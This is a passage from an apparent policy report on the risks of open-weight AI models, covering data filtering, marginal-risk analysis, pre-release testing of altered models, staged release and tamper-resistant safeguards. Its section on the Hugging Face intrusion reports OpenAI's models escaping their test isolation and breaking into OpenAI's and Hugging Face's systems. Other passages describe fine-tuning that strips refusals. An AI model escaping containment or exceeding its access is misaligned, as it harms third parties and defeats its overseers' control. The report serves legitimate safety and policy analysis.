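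The experiment also did not test large models. The filtered models were weaker than other open models of their size, had not been trained as assistants, and were tested only on questions with set answers. A leading model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the chemistry and general biology that a filter leaves in. Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour such as producing abusive text, which doesn't depend on rare facts.

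O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of computing power would not stop someone from retraining a filtered model for longer. They expect good training material to be harder to get. If they are right, the protection from filtering depends on how much of that material other people have already put online.

### Leaving data out of specialised models

The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3 left some data on viruses out of training. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that this made both models noticeably worse at tasks involving those viruses. Some of the same researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on the kind of data its developers had excluded, and its predictions improved.

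The exclusion was therefore at least partly reversible, because the excluded data were publicly available and Evo 2's public weights made it possible to retrain the model on them. Better prediction falls far short of the ability to design a dangerous virus, which these experiments did not test. But they support the view that training data strongly affect what such models can do.

### Graded access to new data

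Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that governments should control the most sensitive biological data before model developers can get them. Their scheme sorts data into five levels, from 0 to 4. Level 0 includes the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Each higher level covers data that could teach a model more about what makes viruses dangerous, and level 4 covers data on variants more dangerous than the natural forms.

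The restrictions increase with each level. A database might check users' identities, log what they download and limit how much they can take. For the most sensitive data, researchers would send their code to a secure computer system and receive only checked results, much as they do when they use OpenSAFELY to study health records in England. If they trained a model on especially hazardous data there, they could not remove its weights from the system.

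The scheme appeared in the journal Science as *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 researchers had endorsed the general idea of controlling data to prevent harmful uses of AI, but not this particular set of levels. Bloomfield and colleagues, who call the levels preliminary, assume that models need laboratory measurements of how viruses behave to learn the most dangerous skills. But some existing models make useful predictions from gene sequences alone. If sequences turn out to be enough, the scheme would have to cover much more data or it would leave a larger risk.

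The main objection is that restricting data could slow medicine and public health. A scientist at the University of Virginia raises it in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), while praising the proposal overall. In early 2020, researchers around the world could start work on tests and vaccines as soon as Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Approval procedures might have delayed them.

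Supporters of the scheme reply that only a narrow band of data would need protection (Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026). Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. Lifting them would resolve much of the problem in the COVID-19 example, provided that officials act quickly. It would help less with research done before an outbreak, such as the years of work on related viruses that the rapid design of COVID-19 vaccines drew on. Even a narrow band of restricted data could include much of what a vaccine researcher needs.

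The scheme would apply only to newly created data, so its value depends on how much more useful future data will be than what is already public, and on whether other countries adopt similar rules. If they do, developers could have less reason to keep biological models closed. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling the data needed for harmful fine-tuning would ease concerns about publishing model weights.

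Restrictions could also apply to the models themselves. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes tiers of access based on the tool's risk and whether the user has a legitimate purpose. This could work for new tools that developers host, but it comes too late for Evo 2. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) considers data and tools alongside controls on the later steps towards harm, including laboratory regulation and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Those controls apply whether someone got advice from an open model, a closed one or a textbook.

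## How much of the harm comes from openness, and does openness help defenders too?

Some of the harm people do with open models would happen anyway. A swindler without an open voice model might use a commercial service, and a hacker without GLM-5.3 might manage with an older model or none. The marginal risk of a release is the difference it makes:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

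The second term covers everything people could still use, including closed models, open models already published, web search and ordinary tools.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this comparison into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, borrowing from the way security engineers analyse threats. Its six steps could apply to an open-weight voice model as follows:

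1. **Identify the threat.** Strangers might phone older people, imitate a grandchild and ask for money.
2. **Estimate the existing risk.** Swindlers already do this with their own voices or with commercial voice-cloning products.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Banks delay suspicious transfers, and families can hang up and call back.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Do swindlers with the open model fool more people than swindlers with the alternatives, given those defences?
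5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk.** Banks might lengthen their delays, for instance.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analyst may not know how many swindlers can install a model.

Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse against these steps and found the research too thin to establish the marginal risk for most kinds. In their own analysis of two cases, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders can run the same searches, and considerable for sexual images of real people.

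In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used the same comparison in a report that President Biden had ordered. It concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act. The NTIA was judging the models of 2024, so its conclusion is weak evidence about a model that can write browser exploits.

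Companies have since used similar comparisons to decide what to publish. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it trained them for harmful tasks and compared them with open-weight models already available. It found that they added at most a small amount of capability in biology, which contributed to its decision to publish. Under its 2025 safety framework, Meta assesses whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its own requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

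### Small additions and a moving baseline

Suppose, using invented numbers, the yearly risk of a serious attack is 5% and a regulator allows any release that adds less than 3 percentage points to that risk.

| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 7% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Second | 7% | 9% | 2 points | 4 points |
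| Third | 9% | 11% | 2 points | 6 points |
| Fourth | 11% | 13% | 2 points | 8 points |
| Fifth | 13% | 15% | 2 points | 10 points |

Each of the five releases passes, yet together they add 10 points, raising the risk from 5% to 15%. If the regulator instead measured each release against the original 5%, the second would fail, but its developer could fairly object that stopping it would prevent only 2 points of risk. The 2-point figure is right for judging one developer's decision, but a policy that permits all five releases should be judged by the full 10 points.

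A worse problem arises when two developers are about to publish equally capable models at the same time. Either model alone would raise the risk by 6 points, but each developer can truthfully argue that its own release adds nothing once the other is out. If both publish on that reasoning, the risk still rises by 6 points.

The baseline also depends on how careful other developers are. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company may freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. Under a marginal test, that first publication makes the next one easier to justify. Failures of closed services have the same effect. An analyst would have found less marginal harm from open image models in early January 2026 than a month earlier, only because Grok was by then altering photos on request to make people appear undressed.

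These problems come more from using marginal risk to decide whether to release a model than from the six steps, which require the analyst to state the baseline. Özcan and colleagues instead want developers to publish weights only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be effectively mitigated, whatever competitors have done. This rule would stop the gradual rise in the table, but it could also block a model that adds almost nothing to what people can already download.

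### What misuse records can show

A count of known cases is the most obvious evidence for the fourth step, though it would leave out most misuse of downloaded models, which goes unseen, while closed providers can see misuse on their own services. Saxe argues that this difference influences attackers' choices. Even a hacker who got past a closed model's refusals left a log of methods and targets for investigators to find. If Saxe is right, the most careful criminals will be among the first to switch to open models, and their cases will be missing from the count.

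The size of the distortion depends on how often each kind of misuse comes to light:

recorded closed cases / recorded open cases = (actual closed cases × share detected) / (actual open cases × share detected)

Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with open models they have downloaded. If AI companies detect half of the first group and investigators trace 2% of the second, the record will show 50 attacks with closed models and two with open ones. It would understate the role of open models, relative to closed ones, by a factor of 25.

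For the same reason, an absence of known cases is weak evidence that few exist. If investigators had an independent 2% chance of tracing each attack, they would have a 36% chance of tracing none out of 50, but only a 2% chance of tracing none out of 200. The absence of known cases is therefore stronger evidence against a very large number of attacks. It is even stronger evidence against a catastrophe, because people would notice a failed power grid whether or not they knew which model the attackers had used.

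Closed providers' records have gaps too. More than 1,000 sessions by the hacker in Addis Ababa produced only ten flags. Records from captured computers avoid part of this bias, since investigators can find them whichever model the attacker used. That hacker used closed models, which is some evidence that criminals didn't need open ones, but the case began before GLM-5.2 existed.

### The dispute over GLM-5.3

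When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it warned that the fallout from the spread of such abilities "could be severe". The podcaster Rob Wiblin predicted "an actual disaster" if the model reached criminals or hostile states. On 28 August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which was about as good as Mythos Preview at building browser exploits.

On 6 October, 39 days later, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, found little public evidence that much had changed. He thought the world "would have been more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. He thought incidents would have increased, but as existing trends sped up, not in a sudden jump. In his view, people who warned that current open models would cripple computer systems had made a testable prediction that was on course to be wrong. He also pointed out that closed models were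 behind most of the documented attacks, according to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*. The detection problem makes this argument about documented attacks much weaker than his first.

A wave of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, including GitLab, followed later that month. People called it "Black October". In a podcast on 25 October, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert and his co-host Florian Brand asked whether they had been wrong and why security experts discussed these events so differently from AI experts. Five days later, Lambert (2026) partly reconsidered in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He still largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it", and stressed that he was not a security expert. He conceded that "fine" was a poor description of the expensive, forced change in how companies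 maintain software, and gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability.

However, Lambert distinguished between technology companies working extra hard and public infrastructure going down. He also argued that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit it.

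On the opposing side, Özcan and colleagues argued in 2025 that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse was not evidence of safety. They said waiting for clear harm could be a serious mistake, since nobody can withdraw a model once it is released. Thirty-nine days is also a short time for criminals to install a new model, build tools around it and carry out attacks that victims then discover. Saxe expects an underground market in access to open models, like the existing ones in malware and stolen passwords, and such a market would take time to grow. Fasano and colleagues' claim was about the abilities available to attackers, and tests can support that claim before anyone counts attacks.

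Security specialists disagree about how bad AI-enabled attacks could get. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) expects AI to bring back a time when widespread flaws caused most incidents. In January 2003, the investment bank where Healey worked in security disconnected from the internet for a week because of the SQL Slammer worm. Experts interviewed in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) think established security controls can largely contain the new threats.

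The rise in disclosed vulnerabilities doesn't establish how much harm openness causes, because people often report flaws so that the software's maker can fix them. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites a forecast of about 66,000 new entries in the public list of flaws in 2026, or 181 a day. By the middle of the year, the number was running 46% above the forecast made in February. AI-assisted discovery was one reason, and a large rise in reports through GitHub was another. One organisation was also working through a backlog of flaws that had never received a number, so some of the increase came from recording old flaws.

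Better evidence for the warnings would be logs on attackers' computers showing that an open-weight model did work that the attacker lacked the skill to do and that closed models had refused. A rise in break-ins by unskilled people would also support the warnings if it began after August 2026 and went well beyond the earlier trend. Lambert's view would gain support if ransom payments, insurance claims and hospital outages kept to their earlier trends for a year or more, or if seized computers showed that criminals used open models only for work they had already done with closed ones. Timing alone would prove little, since closed models improved over the same months.

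### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The best-known argument for using open models in defence comes from an attack by OpenAI's closed models. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI reports that the models got around those controls and attacked its internal systems. They also broke into Hugging Face, which OpenAI had not intended.

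The agents entered Hugging Face's live production systems early in the week of 13 July. They got in by two separate routes and then moved from one system to another, as Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes. The company detected the attack with software that uses AI to look for unusual activity. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This change suggests that its first response was too slow.

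Hugging Face's staff then had to go through more than 17,000 log entries to work out what the agents had done. They first tried a leading closed model from an American company, but its safeguards hindered the work. Attack logs are full of attack commands, and Hugging Face complained that such safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", as Fortune (2026) reported. The staff therefore analysed the logs with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on Hugging Face's own computers.

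Hugging Face also hired outside forensic specialists, reported the attack to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens. It recommended that other defenders have a capable model of their own ready before an incident, according to The Stack.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. According to The Next Web, Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. The incident supports a narrower claim, that GLM-5.2 helped the company understand the attack. The security team had already contained the intrusion before it used the model for the forensic review, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026).

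The marginal test applies to this benefit too. Without an open-weight model, Hugging Face's staff could have read the logs more slowly or applied for vetted access to a closed model. But applying takes time during an emergency, and the logs of a break-in may contain passwords that a company doesn't want to share. A closed service therefore could not easily have replaced the open-weight model.

Open weights played no evident part in the attack, which came from OpenAI's own tests. Keeping the models' weights private did not prevent it. Because OpenAI ran the models, it could study what they had done, which gave it an advantage in the investigation. If someone had attacked with a downloaded model, Hugging Face might have had only its own logs to investigate with. OpenAI has since announced tighter isolation for its tests and closer monitoring of its models' written reasoning.

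### Research and the head start

Outsiders can study an open-weight model without its developer's permission, as two governments and several companies did with GLM-5.3. The developer of a closed model can refuse them access to its internals or change the model between tests.

Developers also publish open-weight models meant for defence. The Next Web reports that Mistral released Shieldstral, a small model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language, and that Cisco released Antares, a set of models that look for flaws in code. A filter such as Shieldstral protects the furniture retailer's assistant much better than it prevents misuse, because people who want harmful answers can run a model without it.

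Keeping a powerful model closed at first also lets defenders use abilities that criminals cannot yet download, which helps if the defenders have access and the resulting fixes reach users. Anthropic gave trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They had almost five months before anyone could download GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. Across hacking skills in general, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

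Saxe thinks the restrictions on Mythos wasted much of this opportunity. Criminals could run GLM-5.2 unobserved, while many security teams and makers of security products had no access to Mythos, a stronger model that its developer monitored around the clock. Saxe would rather get AI to defenders quickly, even if some attackers get access to closed models too. Uren similarly wants governments to spend less effort on guardrails and export bans, and to prepare for a time when anyone can run a model as capable as Mythos on a desktop computer. Both arguments are about how to respond once capable open models exist, so they don't establish that publishing the weights helps defenders more than attackers.

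Some arguments for openness are unrelated to security. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a concentration of power, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). An estimate of marginal risk leaves out this benefit, so a developer needs more than that estimate to decide whether to publish.

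### Software, images and biology

Defenders have the best chance of keeping up when they can fix the system being attacked. A software maker can use the same model as an attacker to find the same flaw, then send all its users a patch. Once they install it, the flaw is gone, no matter how many people have the model.

Because Firefox's code is public, an attacker may be able to study a repair before users receive it. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* examined 18 repairs to Firefox's JavaScript engine and found a median wait of 19 days before release. With that wait, most users will be safe if an attacker needs 25 days to turn a repair into a working exploit, but they are exposed for 18 days if a model cuts the work to one day. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, which would reduce the exposure to about six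 days.

Companies often take weeks or months to install updates. If a company takes 60 days, the faster exploit lengthens its exposure from 35 days to 59. Papadatos observes that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its own. Open models may therefore help a browser maker with a large security team while leaving a hospital worse off, even when both could download the same model.

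Defenders have no comparable repair for sexual images of real people. A woman cannot change her face to stop a model from imitating it, and having a copy of the model doesn't protect her. Defenders can detect images and ask websites to remove them, but only after someone has made them and perhaps shared them. Matching digital fingerprints misses newly made images because it finds only known ones. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models add considerable risk here, and their judgement has held up well, given how many models imitating real women were later shared on public hubs. Their low estimate for software flaws needs revisiting, because open-weight models can now write exploits in addition to searching for flaws.

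In biology, open data and models can help defenders prepare, but a vaccine still takes months to reach people while the disease spreads. A low estimate of marginal risk is less reassuring here, because one mistake could kill many people. The laboratory trial with beginners, for example, could not rule out that AI more than doubled their chance of success. If a developer publishes weights because of such a result and a larger trial later finds that AI does help, the developer cannot take the weights back.

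## What can be checked before release, and how often is it done?

A developer that cannot withdraw its weights after publishing them has to find any serious faults beforehand. The faults it should look for depend on what it is releasing.

For a closed model, testers examine the whole service. They need to find out what the model can do, how well its refusals and filters hold up, and whether the developer would notice abuse. If they miss something, the developer can change the service the next day.

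Testing the finished version of an open-weight model gives only a minimum estimate of the possible harm, because users can alter the model. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to test the most harmful versions that others could plausibly make. They distinguish ordinary users, who don't change the weights, from skilled individuals, professional teams and groups with resources comparable to the developer's. A test based on what a skilled individual can do won't show what a well-funded team could do.

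Under their framework, a developer publishes the weights freely only if both the model and its likely altered versions pose an acceptable risk. The developer restricts or stages the release if the risk is tolerable only with precautions, and suspends the release if the risk is unacceptable. The developer should also repeat the relevant tests after any major change to the model's training, design, available tools or form of release.

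A dataset needs different checks because it does nothing until someone trains a model on it. The publisher has to establish that it contains no illegal material, that nobody has planted anything in it, and that users will receive the same files the publisher examined. LAION-5B failed the first check. In the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) propose that developers share filters for material such as abuse images and weapons instructions. They argue that competitors could cooperate on this because none benefits from having such content in its data.

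### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The best-documented check of an open-weight model is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. Before the release in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger of the two models as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an adversary with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

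They then compared the altered model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, also with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.

| Tests | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, four tests by OpenAI | One point better on one test, worse on three | Clearly better on one test, similar or slightly better on the others |
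| Biology, four tests by SecureBio | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with web access |
| Hacking puzzles from competitions | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | Neither succeeded without hints | Not compared |

One of the biology tests shows why testing only the released version is not enough. The test requires long written answers about creating biological threats, and the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered model scored above 20%, OpenAI's approximate baseline for human experts. However, it did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and the trial with beginners showed that good written answers may not lead to success in a laboratory.

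The alterations made little difference in the hacking tests. The original model had not refused any of them, so removing refusals gained nothing. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the hardest puzzles. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but would probably be noticed when attacking a live system.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk, which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help to create known threats. The company argued that the altered gpt-oss should also be below that level because it was generally no better than o3. It also argued that publishing gpt-oss would add little to what people could already download, because other open-weight models scored about as well on most of the biology tests. In the version of their study presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning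 conference, Wallace and colleagues concluded that the net new harm from the release "is limited".

### How far can the result be trusted?

The first part of the argument depends on how well people could draw out a model's abilities in August 2025. Many of the model's failures in the hacking tests came from managing its time badly, struggling with its tools and giving up on promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking skill. Better agent software might correct some of these faults, and anyone who kept a copy of gpt-oss could run it with that software. The 2025 results therefore don't show the most the model will ever be able to do.

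The second part has held up better. Stronger open-weight models have appeared since, including GLM-5.3, so a criminal has less reason to choose gpt-oss now than when it came out. However, small increases in risk can add up over several releases, so Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider the total as well.

Matching scores also leave out much of what a release decision depends on. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends that a reviewer first name the groups a release would affect and list what each could use instead. The reviewer should then estimate how much the release would add over a fixed period, and state what protection defenders could have in place by when. OpenAI's study covers only part of this, because it compares models only by their test scores. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a model could add more risk than its scores suggest if it is easier to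 run or makes fewer mistakes.

OpenAI also built the model, chose most of the tests, defined the level of risk that would matter and made the release decision itself. SecureBio's tests provide some independent evidence, though they covered only biology. Wallace and colleagues altered gpt-oss to test it at its worst, but compared it with competing open-weight models in their ordinary state. This choice worked against OpenAI's interest, because it probably made gpt-oss appear to add more risk than it did.

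The last objection is that OpenAI's staff worked on the problem for a limited period, while outsiders can continue for years, though almost none have tools or expertise as good as OpenAI's. Wallace and colleagues concede that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability, since their training material was fairly small and covered only some of the relevant skills. The study is therefore good evidence that a capable team could not quickly make gpt-oss much more dangerous than models people already had, but weaker evidence about what all its later users together could do.

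### How often developers test altered versions

Few developers do anything comparable. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by RAND in May 2026, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. They argue that most evaluation methods were designed for closed models and don't account for the particular risks of open ones, and they propose four practices to correct this. Only one of the 37 families met all four, and most met none.

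Casper and colleagues had found much the same in an earlier set of models. They read technical reports for popular language models from ten organisations and for six image and video models that other researchers had linked to deepfakes. The table shows how many reports mentioned each measure as a way to improve safety.

| Measure | Language models (of 10) | Image and video models (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
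| Selecting or filtering training data | 6 | 2 |
| Training that makes safeguards harder to remove | 0 | 0 |
| Tests of altered versions | 1 (gpt-oss) | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 | 0 |
| Ways to trace the model and its derivatives | 0 | 0 |

A developer may have taken a measure without reporting it, and some of the "mentions" are only a sentence long. The two reviews share an author, Stephen Casper, so they are not fully independent. Still, a buyer or regulator who relied on these reports would know almost nothing about how the models behave once altered. The image and video models did worst, although sexual images are the best-documented harm from open weights.

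Z.ai's GLM-4.5 was among the language models whose reports mentioned none of the five measures. Z.ai has since co-written the framework that calls for worst-case tests, and it staged the release of GLM-5.3, so practice may be improving. The Swiss model Apertus is a clearer example of better practice. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), its developers tested each release candidate alongside a version without refusals, to see what the model could do if it did not refuse. They tested in five languages and gave early access to a security company and two Swiss federal bodies, one of which specialises in protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats. The developer's head of safety and security then recommended for or against release. OpenAI's test was more demanding because, besides removing refusals, it tried to add new abilities.

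One reason for the neglect may be that nobody has agreed how to do these tests. Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, and four of them concern testing altered versions:

- building standard tests whose results researchers can compare
- deciding which kinds of alteration a worst-case test should include
- finding out which attacks and defences are worth testing, since nobody can afford to try them all
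- testing thousands of models instead of a few

Without standards, a developer can add a superficial safeguard that passes a few chosen tests and advertise it as protection. The remaining problems concern training data, safeguard protection, staged release and model tracing, in equal numbers.

Filtering training data is the most commonly reported measure, but its effect depends heavily on how it is done. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar closed model trained on the full amount. *Deep Ignorance* used a much stricter filter, which worked. A developer that reports only that it "filtered harmful data" could have had either result.

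### Staged release

Staged release can reveal problems that the developer's testers did not think of, because outsiders use the model in unexpected ways while the developer can still change its safeguards or cancel publication. Staged release can also give defenders a head start.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) estimates the value of that head start with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do. In its model, a laboratory can give a new system to everyone at once or to defenders first, in which case attackers keep using the previous one. The researchers ran the model 150 times for each step from one AI system to the next, varying the uncertain assumptions. Giving defenders the system first was the better choice in 80% to 95% of runs, depending on the step. The share was highest for the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, a large jump in hacking ability,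 because the benefit depended on how far the new system surpassed the old one. Giving defenders early access would therefore achieve less for a system that only matches what attackers can already download.

These results come from a simulation, and they assume that attackers have nothing better than the previous system. They also give little guidance on how long a delay should last. The best head start for Mythos Preview was 12 rounds, but a round of the game does not correspond to a fixed number of days.

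Staging also misses some risks of open-weight models. Partners who use a hosted version can find weaknesses in it, but they learn little about what happens once people can change the weights. A developer could learn more by first offering fine-tuning through its own interface and watching what people do with it. But someone with harmful plans has good reason to wait a few weeks for the weights and then work unobserved.

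Casper and colleagues examine technical ways to extend the controlled stage. A developer could publish most of a model and keep a part on its own computers, so that nobody could run the model without it. But attackers can easily reconstruct small missing parts, and running a model in two places slows it down. A developer could also encrypt the weights, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters, and the larger gpt-oss model has more than a thousand times as many. Finally, a developer could tie a model to particular secure chips, but many users don't have the specialised hardware this requires.

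Staged release depends on whether developers choose to wait. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines, an American developer of open-weight models, promises staged releases, support for defenders and research into separating dangerous abilities from general ones. This is a plan, and a commercial developer will feel pressure to shorten the wait whenever a competitor releases a model first.

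### Making safeguards harder to remove

Some developers and researchers try to train a model so that its safeguards survive later changes. If this worked, it would address the main weakness of open weights. It might also protect people who accidentally weaken a model's refusals while adapting it for ordinary work.

Attempts to make models resist harmful retraining have mostly failed so far. Developers of such methods often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, where each step is one adjustment of the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, the best methods last only several hundred steps when other researchers test them. The methods that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable or less fluent. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *TAMPERBENCH* that the safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested could fail, including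 those of five specially hardened versions.

The gap between inventors' results and other people's is a reason to be cautious about inventors' tests of their own methods. An inventor usually tests against the attacks the method was designed for, while an attacker can choose any attack. Even a large improvement might not be enough, because thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, as Casper and colleagues point out.

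Researchers have also tried teaching models false information about dangerous procedures. According to Casper and colleagues, the false beliefs don't carry over reliably to related questions and can affect other knowledge.

Developers have hardly adopted these methods. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) reports that Google, Meta and xAI had published weights without any safeguards designed to resist tampering. Adding one would probably have made little difference, because the available methods perform poorly.

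A newer approach confines selected abilities to separate parts of a model during training, so the developer can leave those parts out when publishing the weights. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have shown this only on a small scale.

### Tests by government institutes

Government institutes can correct for a developer's interest in a good result, and some have expertise or secret information that companies lack. Their tests of open-weight models have been careful but often come too late to affect the release. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 20 days after the weights came out, and Japan's institute took nine weeks. Such results still help companies decide whether to use a model and help defenders know what to expect. The Swiss bodies that tested Apertus had access before its release, when the developer could still act on what they found.

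The United States has a voluntary programme for reviewing models before release, but it apparently excludes open-weight ones. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objects that this leaves out capable Chinese models that American companies widely use, as well as American open models. Little is publicly known about the programme, so outsiders can't tell how thorough its reviews are.

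*Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, defends the exclusion. It argues that a review examines one fixed version under controlled conditions, whereas an open-weight model keeps changing after publication. It also notes that the recent incidents in which models escaped their tests involved closed models. The first point is a sound objection to reviewing an open-weight model as if it were closed. But reviewers can alter a model before testing it, as OpenAI did, so the point is a better argument for a different kind of review than for no review.

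### Documentation and scanning

The furniture retailer can learn from a model card or technical report what a model was trained on, which tests it passed and which uses its developer advises against. This information helps honest users avoid mistakes and lets researchers check the developer's claims, but it doesn't stop someone who wants to misuse the model.

Documentation also depends on the developer's honesty and thoroughness. Casper and colleagues found that model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered or how much computing power the filtering took, which makes it hard to learn why one filter works and another fails. In principle, a developer could use cryptography to prove that it had left certain data out without revealing the rest, but for a large model the proof currently takes far too much computing power.

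The information can also be lost when people modify a model. Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on using the original model do not reliably carry over to derivatives that others upload. A developer can put a hidden mark in the weights to identify later versions, but common changes such as fine-tuning or compression can make the mark undetectable. Researchers can also infer a model's ancestry by comparing its weights with those of other models. Doing this for a whole hub would take millions of comparisons, and current methods work poorly on models merged from several others.

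Hubs are the last point at which anyone can check a model before the public downloads it. Their scanners catch some known malware, but harmful behaviour in the weights is much harder to detect, because someone has to run the model and test it. Casper and colleagues observe that hubs struggle to find models that break their rules, let alone predict what a model could do if someone altered it further.

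Much of the difficulty is the cost of testing. The Japanese institute spent about $679 to run one hacking test on GLM-5.3. At that price, testing all 2.96 million public model repositories on Hugging Face would cost about $2 billion. Testing the 200 most popular would cost about $136,000 and cover almost half of all downloads. Small models would cost less to test, but a full assessment would take many tests.

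A hub could therefore feasibly check the models that most people use. This would do a lot to protect deployers such as the retailer, who tend to choose popular models. It would be much less effective against misuse, because a model that imitates one woman can cause serious harm even if only a few people download it.

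## Who should carry out the checks?

A hub could afford to test its most popular models, but whether it should have to is a separate question. Its owner could argue that the developer knows each model better, or that the company selling the finished product makes the money. Five considerations are relevant to who should be responsible, and they often lead to different answers.

Someone who knows a system well can find its faults most easily. Someone who still controls it can act on test results, whereas a developer that tests its model's weights a month after publishing them can only issue a warning. Profit matters because a company that earns money from a risky activity while others bear the harm will do too much of it. Ability to pay matters because tests and compensation cost money. A rule also achieves little if nobody can enforce it, for instance against an anonymous uploader.

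| Candidate | What it knows | When it can prevent harm | Profits? | Can pay? | Can the law reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its data, training and tests | Until release | Often | Large ones can | Yes, unless abroad |
| Modifier | What it changed | Until upload | Sometimes | Rarely | Often anonymous |
| Host | Uploads, complaints, downloads | Any time, except for copies already downloaded | Usually | Large ones can | Yes, unless abroad |
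| Deployer | Its customers and tools | Any time, within its product | Usually | Varies | Usually |
| Data publisher | Where the data came from | Until others copy it | Seldom | Seldom | Usually |
| Provider of computing power | Who rents chips, and how many | During the rental | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| Government | Threats, including secret ones | Before release, if it has the power | No | Yes | Answers to courts and voters |

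The choice of who runs a test should depend more on who has the relevant knowledge and control than on who profits or has money. Profit and money matter more in deciding who should pay for it. For example, a deployer could pay a modifier to test its model.

Early tests also avoid repetition. If 500 shops use the same fine-tuned model, one test by the modifier can replace 500 tests by the shops. However, only the shops can test how the model behaves with their own tools and customer records.

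### Developers and tiered release

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, object to letting each developer decide for itself whether to publish weights. OpenAI tested a worst-case version of gpt-oss before publishing the model. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

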